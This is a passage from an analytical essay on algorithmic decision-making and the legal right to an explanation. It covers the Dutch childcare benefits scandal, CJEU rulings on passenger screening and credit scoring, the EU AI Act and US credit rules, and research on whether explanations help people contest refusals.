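The second Dutch case did far more damage. The Netherlands pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checks whether they were entitled to it. For more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Many lost their savings, their homes or their jobs. Officials initially estimated that around 26,000 parents were affected, but by late 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

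The debts were so large because of a rule unrelated to machine learning. If parents could not account for a small part of their childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family had costs of €10,000, of which the state paid €9,000, or 90%. The family was supposed to pay the other €1,000 but could prove only €800. The authority would reclaim all €9,000. A proportionate rule would give the family 90% of the €9,800 they could account for, which is €8,820, and reclaim €180.

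From 2013 the authority used a risk-classification model to help choose whom to investigate. The model, trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications, gave each application a score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the officials received no information about why an application had scored high. Danaher had warned of this situation, in which the person in charge has no means to challenge the model's output. An official who sees only that a family is rated high-risk may well start looking for fraud and treat a missing receipt as confirmation.

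One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Somebody had put nationality on the list of inputs, and anyone who read the list could have objected without special knowledge of machine learning. A more complex model might have picked up nationality indirectly, from addresses or family size. Reading the list would not have revealed that, but comparing how often the model flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would have.

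The model cannot account for most of the scandal. Officials had been demanding full repayment for years before they introduced the model. They also investigated whole childcare agencies on their own suspicions and treated the parents who used them as likely fraudsters. In one case, in 2014, they stopped the benefits of about 300 families. Officials made these decisions themselves and could have explained them if anyone had forced them to.

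Secrecy made the harm last longer. Parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost completely blacked out, and officials sometimes gave judges incomplete records. Parents often could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. Complexity may be part of the reason nobody explained the high scores, but the authority could have given its officials a list of the main factors. As far as the public record shows, the authority failed to provide information that engineers knew how to extract.

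Both cases support the first premise of the democratic argument, since people suffered when they could not learn the state's reasons. They give much less support to its most ambitious conclusion, that an opaque system lacks legitimacy even when its decisions are accurate. Nobody established that SyRI was accurate, and the childcare model helped select people for treatment that would have been unjust however well it predicted their mistakes.

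They also show the limits of a right to reasons. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, knew about the all-or-nothing rule and upheld it in case after case for years because it believed the law left no room for leniency. In October 2019 it changed its mind and allowed the authority to reclaim only part of the money. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed the judges, along with officials, ministers and parliament.

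## Courts and legislatures decide what must be explained, 2022 to 2026

The judges who struck down SyRI never learned what kind of model the state was using, so they did not have to decide how the law should treat a model that nobody can understand even after it is disclosed. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) came closer to that question in June 2022, when it barred a technology. Most later rulings and laws instead let organisations use complex systems but required them to give someone an explanation.

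### A ban on self-learning systems for screening passengers

A 2016 directive on passenger name records (PNR) requires airlines to send booking data to a special police unit in each EU country. The unit's computers compare every passenger with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria", such as paying cash at the last moment for a flight on a drug-trafficking route. An officer must review each match before the unit passes it on. A Belgian human-rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of these rules.

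In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the CJEU upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading. The judges held in paragraph 194 that the word "pre-determined" excludes self-learning AI "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. They added in paragraph 195 that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to tell why a program had picked out a particular passenger. The officer's review could then become pointless, and passengers might lose "their right to an effective judicial remedy", which Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. The judges were especially concerned with passengers who want to show that a match was discriminatory.

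This ruling comes closer to the legal-democratic view than any other in the dispute, because the judges objected to opacity's effect on a right. They were also worried about errors. François Biltgen, who sat on the case, notes in a speech that five out of six people the automated screening flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches (Biltgen 2024, *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*). The CJEU therefore made the whole scheme depend on the human review that follows, and officers have little to review if they know only that the computer flagged someone.

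Biltgen traces the same concern back to a case that involved no machine learning. Spain had refused a visa and entry to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens because Germany had entered alerts about them, without giving reasons, in a shared police database. In 2006 the CJEU ruled that Spain could not refuse people on that basis without checking whether they posed a threat. The alerts were as opaque to Spanish officials as a neural network would be, although the officials might have learned the reasons by asking Germany.

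### How far the ban reaches

Lawyers disagree about what the CJEU prohibited. Rotenberg (2022) thinks the court "drew a red line" for machine learning. In *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Evelien Brouwer thinks the ban covers even developing the criteria. In *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Janneke Gerards finds paragraph 194 "rather ambiguous" and suggests that police may still use machine learning to set criteria if they meet very strict conditions.

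Much of the disagreement arises because paragraph 194 is about systems that change themselves, while paragraph 195 is about systems that people cannot follow. Suppose a police unit adapted the loan network to score passengers.

| System | Paragraph 194 (changes itself) | Paragraph 195 (nobody can follow it) |
|---|---|---|
| six weights, fixed after training | no objection | no objection |
| six weights, retrained every night with no human check | excluded | weak objection, since an officer can read each night's weights |
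| a billion weights, fixed after training | arguably allowed | full objection |
| a readable rule that an officer writes after a network finds a pattern | no objection | no objection |

The third row is the hard case and the most realistic one. A network whose weights no longer change is in some sense "pre-determined", but a passenger it flags can find out no more about the reason than if the network were still learning. The CJEU's reasoning about remedies therefore seems to exclude such a network, although its wording about self-learning does not. A government could reply that the judges wrote only that it "might" be impossible to understand a match, and try to prove that its own network can be explained.

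Excluding the neural network does not guarantee a fair review. Gerards points out that the CJEU would let officers draw on their experience of how suspects behave, which can be full of stereotypes. In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula note that police are looking for very few people among hundreds of millions of passengers. If one passenger in a million is a real suspect and the criteria wrongly match one innocent person in a thousand, screening 300 million passengers produces about 300,000 false matches and at most 300 correct ones. Officers would have to check every match by hand, and Thönnes and Vavoula cite evidence that reviewers tend to accept the computer's suggestion when it fits their own prejudices.

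The CJEU also decided who may see the criteria. The authorities need not show them to the passenger during the administrative procedure, but they must make sure the passenger can understand how the criteria and the programs work. If the passenger goes to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. This requirement would have prevented the situation in the SyRI case. Brouwer asks how people refused boarding can judge their chances in court before they know the criteria, and there is no good answer in the ruling.

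All of this interprets one directive, and few other laws contain the word "pre-determined". The argument from Article 47 could extend to other laws, because the Charter applies wherever EU law does. However, the CJEU did not impose a ban when it faced a similar problem in cases about credit.

### A credit score can be the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan because of her score, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said that the data it had used and their weights were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

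In December 2023 the CJEU held in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it when agreeing to or ending a contract. In this case a low score had led to a refusal almost every time. The ruling closed a gap in the right to an explanation. If only the bank had made a decision, as SCHUFA argued, nobody would have owed the applicant an explanation of the score, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

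The obstacle here was the way two companies had divided their work, which no explanation method could have changed. A bank could still try to evade the ruling by combining the score with other information and claiming that it no longer draws strongly on the score, and the judges did not say how much weight is too much. But they did make it harder for a company to escape the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

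### The customer who could not have a ten-euro phone contract

The next case settled what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer, CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found, through an automated assessment, that she could not afford it. When CK asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

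An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed CK a better explanation. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she should get. The expert asked for a great deal:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor
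- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation

The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. It based this on Article 15, the provision about "meaningful information" that scholars had argued over since 2016, and on that provision's purpose, because people cannot properly use their right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had argued much the same in 2017. The CJEU also relied on recital 71, which their opponents had dismissed as non-binding.

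The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use them. The judges added that the complexity of a company's operations does not excuse it from this duty. They suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is the kind of counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017.

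Companies cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against CK's and decides how much she may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access when a trade secret was at stake.

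### What the ruling asks of a system that nobody can follow

The bank could easily comply for the six-weight loan network, because a short explanation can describe exactly what the network did. It could tell the applicant with income 0.7 and debt 0.8 that debt counts four times as much as income, that both lower the score at these levels, and that anyone scoring zero or less gets no loan.

A network with a billion weights is much harder to explain both briefly and exactly. An explanation that a borrower can read will leave out almost everything, so it will be wrong somewhere, as Rudin argued. The duty to be intelligible therefore conflicts with the duty to describe what the system actually did. Dun & Bradstreet had pleaded secrecy, and the CJEU did not discuss this conflict, perhaps because nobody had told it that the company's system was too complex to explain.

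Counterfactuals only partly solve the problem of explaining an opaque network. A bank can test a statement such as "with debt below 0.6 you would have got the loan" by running the network again, however large it is. But such a statement can be true without revealing the model's worst feature, as happened with the six-weight network. A counterfactual probably satisfies the law only when it reveals the principles applied, because the CJEU's formal answer to the Vienna court requires an explanation of procedure and principles and does not mention counterfactuals.

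The judges did not declare unexplainable systems illegal, but a company that uses one breaks the law each time it fails to give an adequate explanation to a refused customer who asks for one. Fines for violating people's rights under the GDPR can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. This gives lenders a strong reason to use readable models, as Rudin wanted. The experiments on contesting decisions bear on whether any existing explanation method could satisfy the ruling for a large network, which is partly an empirical question.

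CK would also have trouble checking whether an explanation was true, and she had already received one that contradicted the facts. The expert's list of other people's scores would have let her check, but it raises privacy problems, and the CJEU left it to authorities and courts to review such material. Her protection therefore depends on whether those officials have the time and skill to test what the company tells them.

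### The AI Act divides the duty among several parties

The rights in the GDPR begin with a person's request, while the AI Act starts much earlier, with the company that builds the system. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems used to evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. If a software vendor sells the billion-weight network to the bank, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

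Before selling the network, the vendor must compile the technical documentation required by Annex IV of the Act. This covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from and the test results. Authorities can ask for the file, but borrowers have no right to see it. These are more or less the records that Kroll wanted engineers to keep, and a vendor can write most of them without being able to explain any particular refusal.

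Article 13 sets out the vendor's duties to the bank. The system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which circumstances make it risky to use. They must also describe any technical features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable", and a vendor whose product has no such features will probably rely on that phrase.

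Article 14 requires human oversight. The vendor must design the network so that the bank's staff can understand its limits, interpret its scores, override them, stop the system, and stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. The bank must assign competent people to this oversight. The Dutch tax officials who saw a high risk score without a reason could hardly have met this standard. But the Act does not specify how well an overseer must understand a particular score, and someone can override a score without understanding it.

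Only Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), addresses the refused borrower. The bank must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies to decisions that a human makes based on the system's output, so it covers cases outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. But it seems to require less. A bank might comply by saying that the score was decisive and that debt was the main factor, without setting out the principles that the CJEU required in CK's case. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so the stronger GDPR duty still applies for people who can use it.

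This arrangement is weak because the bank must explain a system that the vendor built, and it may know only what the vendor's instructions contain. SCHUFA's customers were in the same position, so the CJEU placed the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which had the knowledge. The AI Act instead places that duty on the bank and relies on Article 13 to make the vendor provide the necessary information.

### Why the dates moved

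Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force a few days earlier and postponed them, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as credit, hiring and policing. For AI in products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The original date for products was a year earlier, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

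In the regulation's preamble, the European Union blames the delay partly on technical standards that were not ready and on national authorities that were slow to set up compliance bodies. Parliament and the member states had agreed that a system must be "sufficiently transparent", but left standards committees to work out what that means for a vendor. So the law was delayed partly because engineers had to decide how much a bank or an overseer is entitled to understand, which is not really an engineering question.

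The effect on Article 86 is less clear. The postponement covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates. On that basis, borrowers have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the section that defines high-risk systems is among those postponed. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain until December 2027, and the CJEU has not yet settled the point.

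Some systems may stay exempt for longer. The European Union will apply the new requirements to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes substantially after the relevant date, and the regulation does not define "substantially". A bank that buys its network in November 2027 and does not substantially change the design could use it for years without the documentation that a competitor buying one a month later would need.

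### Borrowers in Europe get a right of their own

Directive (EU) 2023/2225, the new Consumer Credit Directive, gives loan applicants a right to an explanation of automated credit assessments before the AI Act does. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a lender assesses creditworthiness using automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing, a chance to express a view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay and disclose any use of automated processing.

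The word "involves" makes this right wider than the one in the GDPR, because it applies whether or not an employee made the final decision and however much the lender relied on the score. The directive also pairs the explanation with a review. The applicant with income 0.7 and debt 0.6 could learn that someone with the same debt and a lower income would have got the loan, and then ask a person at the bank to reconsider. The directive does not require the reviewer to understand the model. If the bank uses the billion-weight network, the reviewer might have to assess the application from scratch, which would at least give the applicant a real second opinion.

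### American lenders lose the guidance and keep the duty

In the United States, lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces this duty, said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so makes them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that they cannot defend themselves by claiming not to understand their own models. The bureau also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

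A duty to explain with no exception for complexity in effect bars a lender from using any model whose decisions it cannot explain. The bureau stated this conclusion explicitly, while the CJEU left companies to infer it.

A second circular, in September 2023, covered the sample form from which most lenders copy their reasons. The bureau said lenders may not choose the closest reason on the form if it does not accurately describe why they refused someone. If a lender cuts a customer's credit because of where the customer shops, for example, "purchasing history" is too vague, and the notice may have to identify the kind of shop or goods. For the loan network, an accurate notice to the applicant with income 0.7 and debt 0.6 ought to include the reason "income too high". The form lists no such reason, and a bank that had to give it would probably fix the model before sending the notice.

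In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents, saying it wanted to reduce compliance burdens. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B did not change. They still require lenders to give specific reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to understand. A court could reach the bureau's 2022 conclusion from the statute alone. Until one does, a lender with an opaque model faces less pressure, because the agency most likely to pursue it has withdrawn its interpretation of the law.

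Colorado has gone further than federal law, though not as far as it first planned. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed that law, then replaced it in 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new act covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. After an unfavourable decision, the company must explain to the person in plain language the decision and the tool's role in it, and offer a way to correct wrong data and have a human review the result. The act keeps the individual explanation but drops the general duty of care, which was aimed at patterns across many decisions. This is roughly the reverse of what Kroll, or Edwards and Veale, would have advised.

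### Who owes what, and from when

| Instrument | Duty | Who owes it to whom | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNR directive, as read in *Ligue des droits humains* | no self-learning criteria; the passenger can understand how the criteria work; a court can examine everything | police units and other authorities, to passengers and courts | ruling of 21 June 2022 |
| GDPR Article 22, as read in *SCHUFA* | treat a score as an automated decision if others draw strongly on it | scoring company, to the person scored | ruling of 7 December 2023 |
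| GDPR Article 15, as read in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | explain the procedure and principles actually applied | company responsible for the automated decision, to the person affected; trade secrets go to an authority or court | ruling of 27 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Annex IV | technical documentation | provider, to authorities | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 13 | a system whose output can be interpreted, with instructions | provider, to deployer | same dates |
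| AI Act, Article 14 | human oversight | provider designs for it and deployer supplies the staff, for the benefit of those affected | same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | deployer, to the person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper; disputable until 2 December 2027 |
| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 | explanation, human intervention and review | lender, to consumer | 20 November 2026 |
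| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | specific principal reasons for a refusal | lender, to applicant | since the 1970s; circulars of 2022 and 2023 withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | plain-language account, correction of data and human review | company using the tool, to the person affected | 1 January 2027 |

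## Whether an explanation lets a person overturn a decision, 2022 to 2026

The EU's Court of Justice recognised a right to an explanation largely so that people could contest automated decisions. An applicant who contests a refusal has to show that it was wrong, and knowing how it was made is not enough to do that. Since 2022, researchers have asked whether the usual explanation methods can help applicants show that a decision was wrong.

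### The bank chooses the explanation

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the best explanation, as when engineers debug their own model or a company builds a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, the giver and the receiver of the explanation want different things. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to dispute the refusal, so it has a motive to pick one that is hard to challenge.

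The choice of method, settings and comparison group changed the explanations for the six-weight loan network. Bordt and colleagues found a similar range of possible explanations in real data, where the choice of model mattered too. In a public dataset of German loan applicants, a common type of model gave more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a typical applicant under one model still worked under another model that had made the same decision.

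SHAP's explanations also varied. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest (which combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently for each model. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

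A bank's freedom to choose among equally accurate models is harder to police than deliberate cheating. A regulator who reads the code might find a hidden detector like the one Slack and colleagues built, but would struggle to argue that the bank should have trained a different model.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. This is right for questions such as how much income contributed to a refusal, because the answer depends on the explanation method. But the conclusion is too broad, because other questions have a definite answer. For example, anyone who can run the model can find out whether the bank would have approved the same applicant with a debt of 0.5.

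They also argue that an inspector who wants to check a bank's explanations has to be able to run its model on chosen cases, and so might as well ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination directly. Regulators can do this if the law gives them access to the model, but applicants usually have only the explanation.

### What an honest explanation reveals

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues ask what people can learn from an explanation that the bank computes perfectly and reports honestly.

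Let F be the set of models that the applicant thinks the bank might be using. It reflects what the applicant already knows, for instance that the model is a decision tree. Let f be the bank's actual model and x₀ the applicant's details. The score narrows F, and the explanation may narrow it further:

- F_predict contains every model g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀), so all of them give this applicant the same score.
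- F_explain contains the models in F_predict that would also give this applicant the same explanation.

Each model in F_predict gives a list of scores to a randomly chosen group of other people. The explanation rules out a list if no model in F_explain could produce it. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough group, there is some chance that it rules out at least one list. It is uninformative if, with probability 1, it rules out none, however large the group is. In that case, the applicant learns nothing certain from the explanation about how the bank would treat those people, beyond what the score had already shown.

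The bar is low. An explanation passes even if it only restricts the scores of people who are almost identical to the applicant.

Consider the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.8, who learns that the score is −0.8 and that the gradient is −1 for income and −4 for debt. The six-weight network fits these facts. So does a sensible rule, *i* − 2*d* + 0.2, with tiny waves added:

score = i − 2d + 0.2 − 0.002·sin(1000(i − 0.6)) − 0.002·sin(1000(d − 0.8))

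The waves change the score by at most 0.004, but they are steep enough that the gradient for this applicant exactly matches the network's.

| Income | Debt | Six-weight network | Wavy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8, refused | −0.8, refused |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.9, refused | −0.7, refused |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1, approved | −0.5, refused |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | −0.2, refused | 0.1, approved |

A pay rise of 0.1 lowers the applicant's score under the network and raises it under the wavy model. The gradient is correct for both, so the applicant can't use it to tell whether the pay rise would lower or raise their score.

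The bank could solve this by also telling the applicant that the network's gradient is the same for everyone within a distance of 0.17 of them. The wavy model's gradient changes completely within about 0.003, so the applicant could then rule that model out and conclude that the pay rise would hurt.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several methods. One of them, anchors, explains a decision with a rule such as "the bank refuses 95% of people with debt above 0.7".

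| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the applicant also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one of limited steepness, or any polynomial | the gradient changes only gradually, or the polynomial has limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each input | the model is a single tree of limited depth |
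| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has limited depth |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | the tree has limited depth, or the function has limited steepness and the bank reports the counterfactual's score |

There are two exceptions. An anchor that always holds is informative for trees of any depth, because it fixes the decision for a whole group of people. A counterfactual is informative for all the models in its row if it is the nearest one, since everyone closer to the applicant must then get the same decision as the applicant. Practical search programs are not guaranteed to find the nearest one.

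The result for sums of trees is surprising because Caruana's readable pneumonia model was also a sum of separate terms. A doctor who sees all of that model's curves learns a great deal, but SHAP shows only one point on each curve. The negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that any anchors among them do not overlap.

These theorems cover only tabular data, such as loan applications, and not images or language. They also consider only what an applicant can rule out with certainty. Few banks would build the wavy model, so an applicant could reasonably assume that their bank had not. SHAP is informative for models that treat everyone in the same cell of a fixed grid alike, as a bank does if it rounds income and debt to the nearest hundredth. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still help engineers find bugs.

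Still, the theorems identify a gap in most explanations, which don't reliably state how simple or stable the model is. Engineers can sometimes fill this gap by building a simpler model or by proving how a complicated one behaves on inputs close to the applicant's.

### Finding an error near the applicant

A loan applicant who learns something true about the model may still have no case for reversing the decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) judge a bank's decision by the bank's own standards. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and it accepts some risk by approving anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold. By those standards, there are four levels of error, ranked from the strongest ground for a complaint to the weakest.

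| Level | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | the bank refused someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | the facts about the applicant, properly assessed, put the chance of repayment above the threshold, but the bank refused |
| Somewhere contestability | the bank would make the wrong decision about someone similar |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | the model misjudges the chance of repayment for someone similar, though its decisions may all be right |

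Only the top two levels give the bank a reason to reverse its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals and anchors can establish at most the third level, and LIME at most the fourth, even when people combine these methods with correct intuitions about lending.

They illustrate this with a decision tree trained on 800 German loan records. It refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make approval easier, so the model has probably made a mistake, but the mistake might be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

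The six-weight network has the same problem. It refuses an applicant with income 0.7 and debt 0.6 but approves one with income 0.5 and the same debt. The higher earner has good reason to complain, but the bank could remove the inconsistency by refusing both.

The German example makes explanations look somewhat worse than they need to. Its decision tree had no depth limit and was right 68% of the time on test data, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A tree three levels deep reached 73%, and any applicant could have read it. But the argument doesn't depend on the model being bad, because an oddity in one case never shows which of two similar decisions is wrong.

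### Evidence that should change the bank's mind

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal.

Models that are about equally accurate can give the same applicant different decisions. Suppose the bank trains its model 100 times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting weights, and the results are about equally accurate. Sixty of the models refuse the applicant and forty approve. Whichever decision is right, at least forty models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

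This argument is weaker than it looks, because the 40% describes how the bank chooses a model, not whether this refusal was right. A correct refusal is still correct however many other models disagree. But an even split does show that the outcome depended partly on luck, which seems a good reason for a person to review the file.

One ground for challenging a refusal is that the data are wrong. The bank may have recorded someone else's court judgment because the names matched. Suppose it recorded a debt of 0.8 for an applicant with income 0.6 whose debt is really 0.5. On the correct figures, the six-weight network gives a score of 0.4 and approves the loan. The bank can hardly dispute that result, because its own model produced it.

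*The model ignored a decisive fact.* When software flags a student for cheating, the student can produce early drafts and a version history showing that the work is genuine. The flag may have been reasonable given the software's data, which did not include the drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model makes no more errors on average when it takes extra facts into account. In practice, the school or bank has no model that includes the new fact, so the student or applicant has to persuade a person that it matters.

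None of this evidence requires anyone to understand the network. Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR may already entitle people to this evidence, because Article 22 lets them express their point of view and recital 71 calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors. The argument about data is easy to accept, but it is less clear that a bank must train extra models for an applicant's benefit. The Court of Justice has not decided that question.

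Their approach deliberately takes the bank's standards as given. An applicant who thinks the threshold is too strict, or that the bank should not consider age at all, needs an ethical or legal argument instead.

### Enough to start a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more hopeful about explanations, mainly because they require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the German applicant who should have asked for a larger loan has a good case for a review. The two papers therefore disagree more about what the applicant has to prove at the start than about counterfactuals.

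Huang and Grote also show why the counterfactual that a bank or an employer would normally send is often the wrong one for challenging a decision. Suppose an employer rejects Kenji, who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The usual search looks for the smallest change, so it might report only the missing year. That helps him plan his next application, but he would need the fact about race to challenge this decision. Discrimination complaints mostly concern things people can't change, which advice about recourse leaves out.

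A model might favour only white men, so that changing race alone or sex alone makes no difference to a black woman's application, and the bias shows only when both are changed together. With ten protected characteristics and one alternative value for each, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

Two of their other examples fit the categories that Freiesleben and colleagues use. In one, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, who is vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation given is that he would not be if he ate meat. Vegan diets often lack iron, so the pattern is generally sensible. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. From the explanation, he can see which missing fact to bring to the doctor, though it doesn't prove the prediction wrong.

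Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover this from a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to approval, only if it happened to mention that ratio, so it would be simpler to show her the file.

Huang and Grote propose that applicants should be able to ask the model their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after a personality test, could have asked whether a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have needed to show that his bipolar disorder caused the low result and had no bearing on the job. Banks would have to limit the number of questions, because people could use the answers to copy the model or infer other people's data. Paying the case workers would also make counterfactual explanations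 more expensive than they seemed in 2017.

### A right to test the system

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) develops the same idea into a legal right. Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail, of which explanations address only the first: people don't know why the decision was made, they can't check the explanation, they have nowhere to appeal, the appeal body has no clear standards, or a successful appeal changes nothing.

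Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries, of which courts and regulators had resolved 120. People who had obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those without such evidence succeeded in 1 of 11. Among those with evidence, the success rate was 92% to 94% whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail, vaguely or not at all. The four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

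These figures are fairly weak evidence, though they look decisive. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and strong cases are more likely both to get access and to succeed, as Stewart acknowledges. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50. People who can make such a claim already have much of what they need to win. The comparison between good and bad explanations is more interesting, because it is harder to see why selection would hide a large benefit from explanations, though there are very few cases without access.

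Claimants lost six cases about online platforms even though they had full evidence about the algorithms. A better explanation could not have changed those results, because Section 230, an American law, protected the platforms from liability for what their users posted.

Under Stewart's proposal, anyone who receives an adverse decision could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application to the same version of the model. In one example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring program that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference, but she would not automatically get the job.

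Such a test avoids the problem that Günther and colleagues identified, because Maria sees the model's output for a younger applicant and doesn't have to infer it, however large the network is.

The test depends on the employer's honesty. A company could make the test system behave better than the real one, much as Slack's model behaved well whenever it detected an artificial case. Stewart suggests mandatory logs, unannounced inspections and penalties. Lawmakers could introduce all of these without waiting for advances in interpretability.

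### Justifications instead of technical explanations

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) wants banks to give borrowers a justification, meaning the relevant facts and rules and an argument connecting them to the decision. Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score to a Polish court that hears an expert witness. The court may rely on the expert, but it can't simply write in its judgment that the expert has decided the case.

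Górski cites studies of how lawyers react to common explanation methods. Participants who were shown passages of text highlighted by LIME and similar tools were unsure how to interpret them. Tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally work with. A borrower with no legal training is unlikely to understand such explanations any better.

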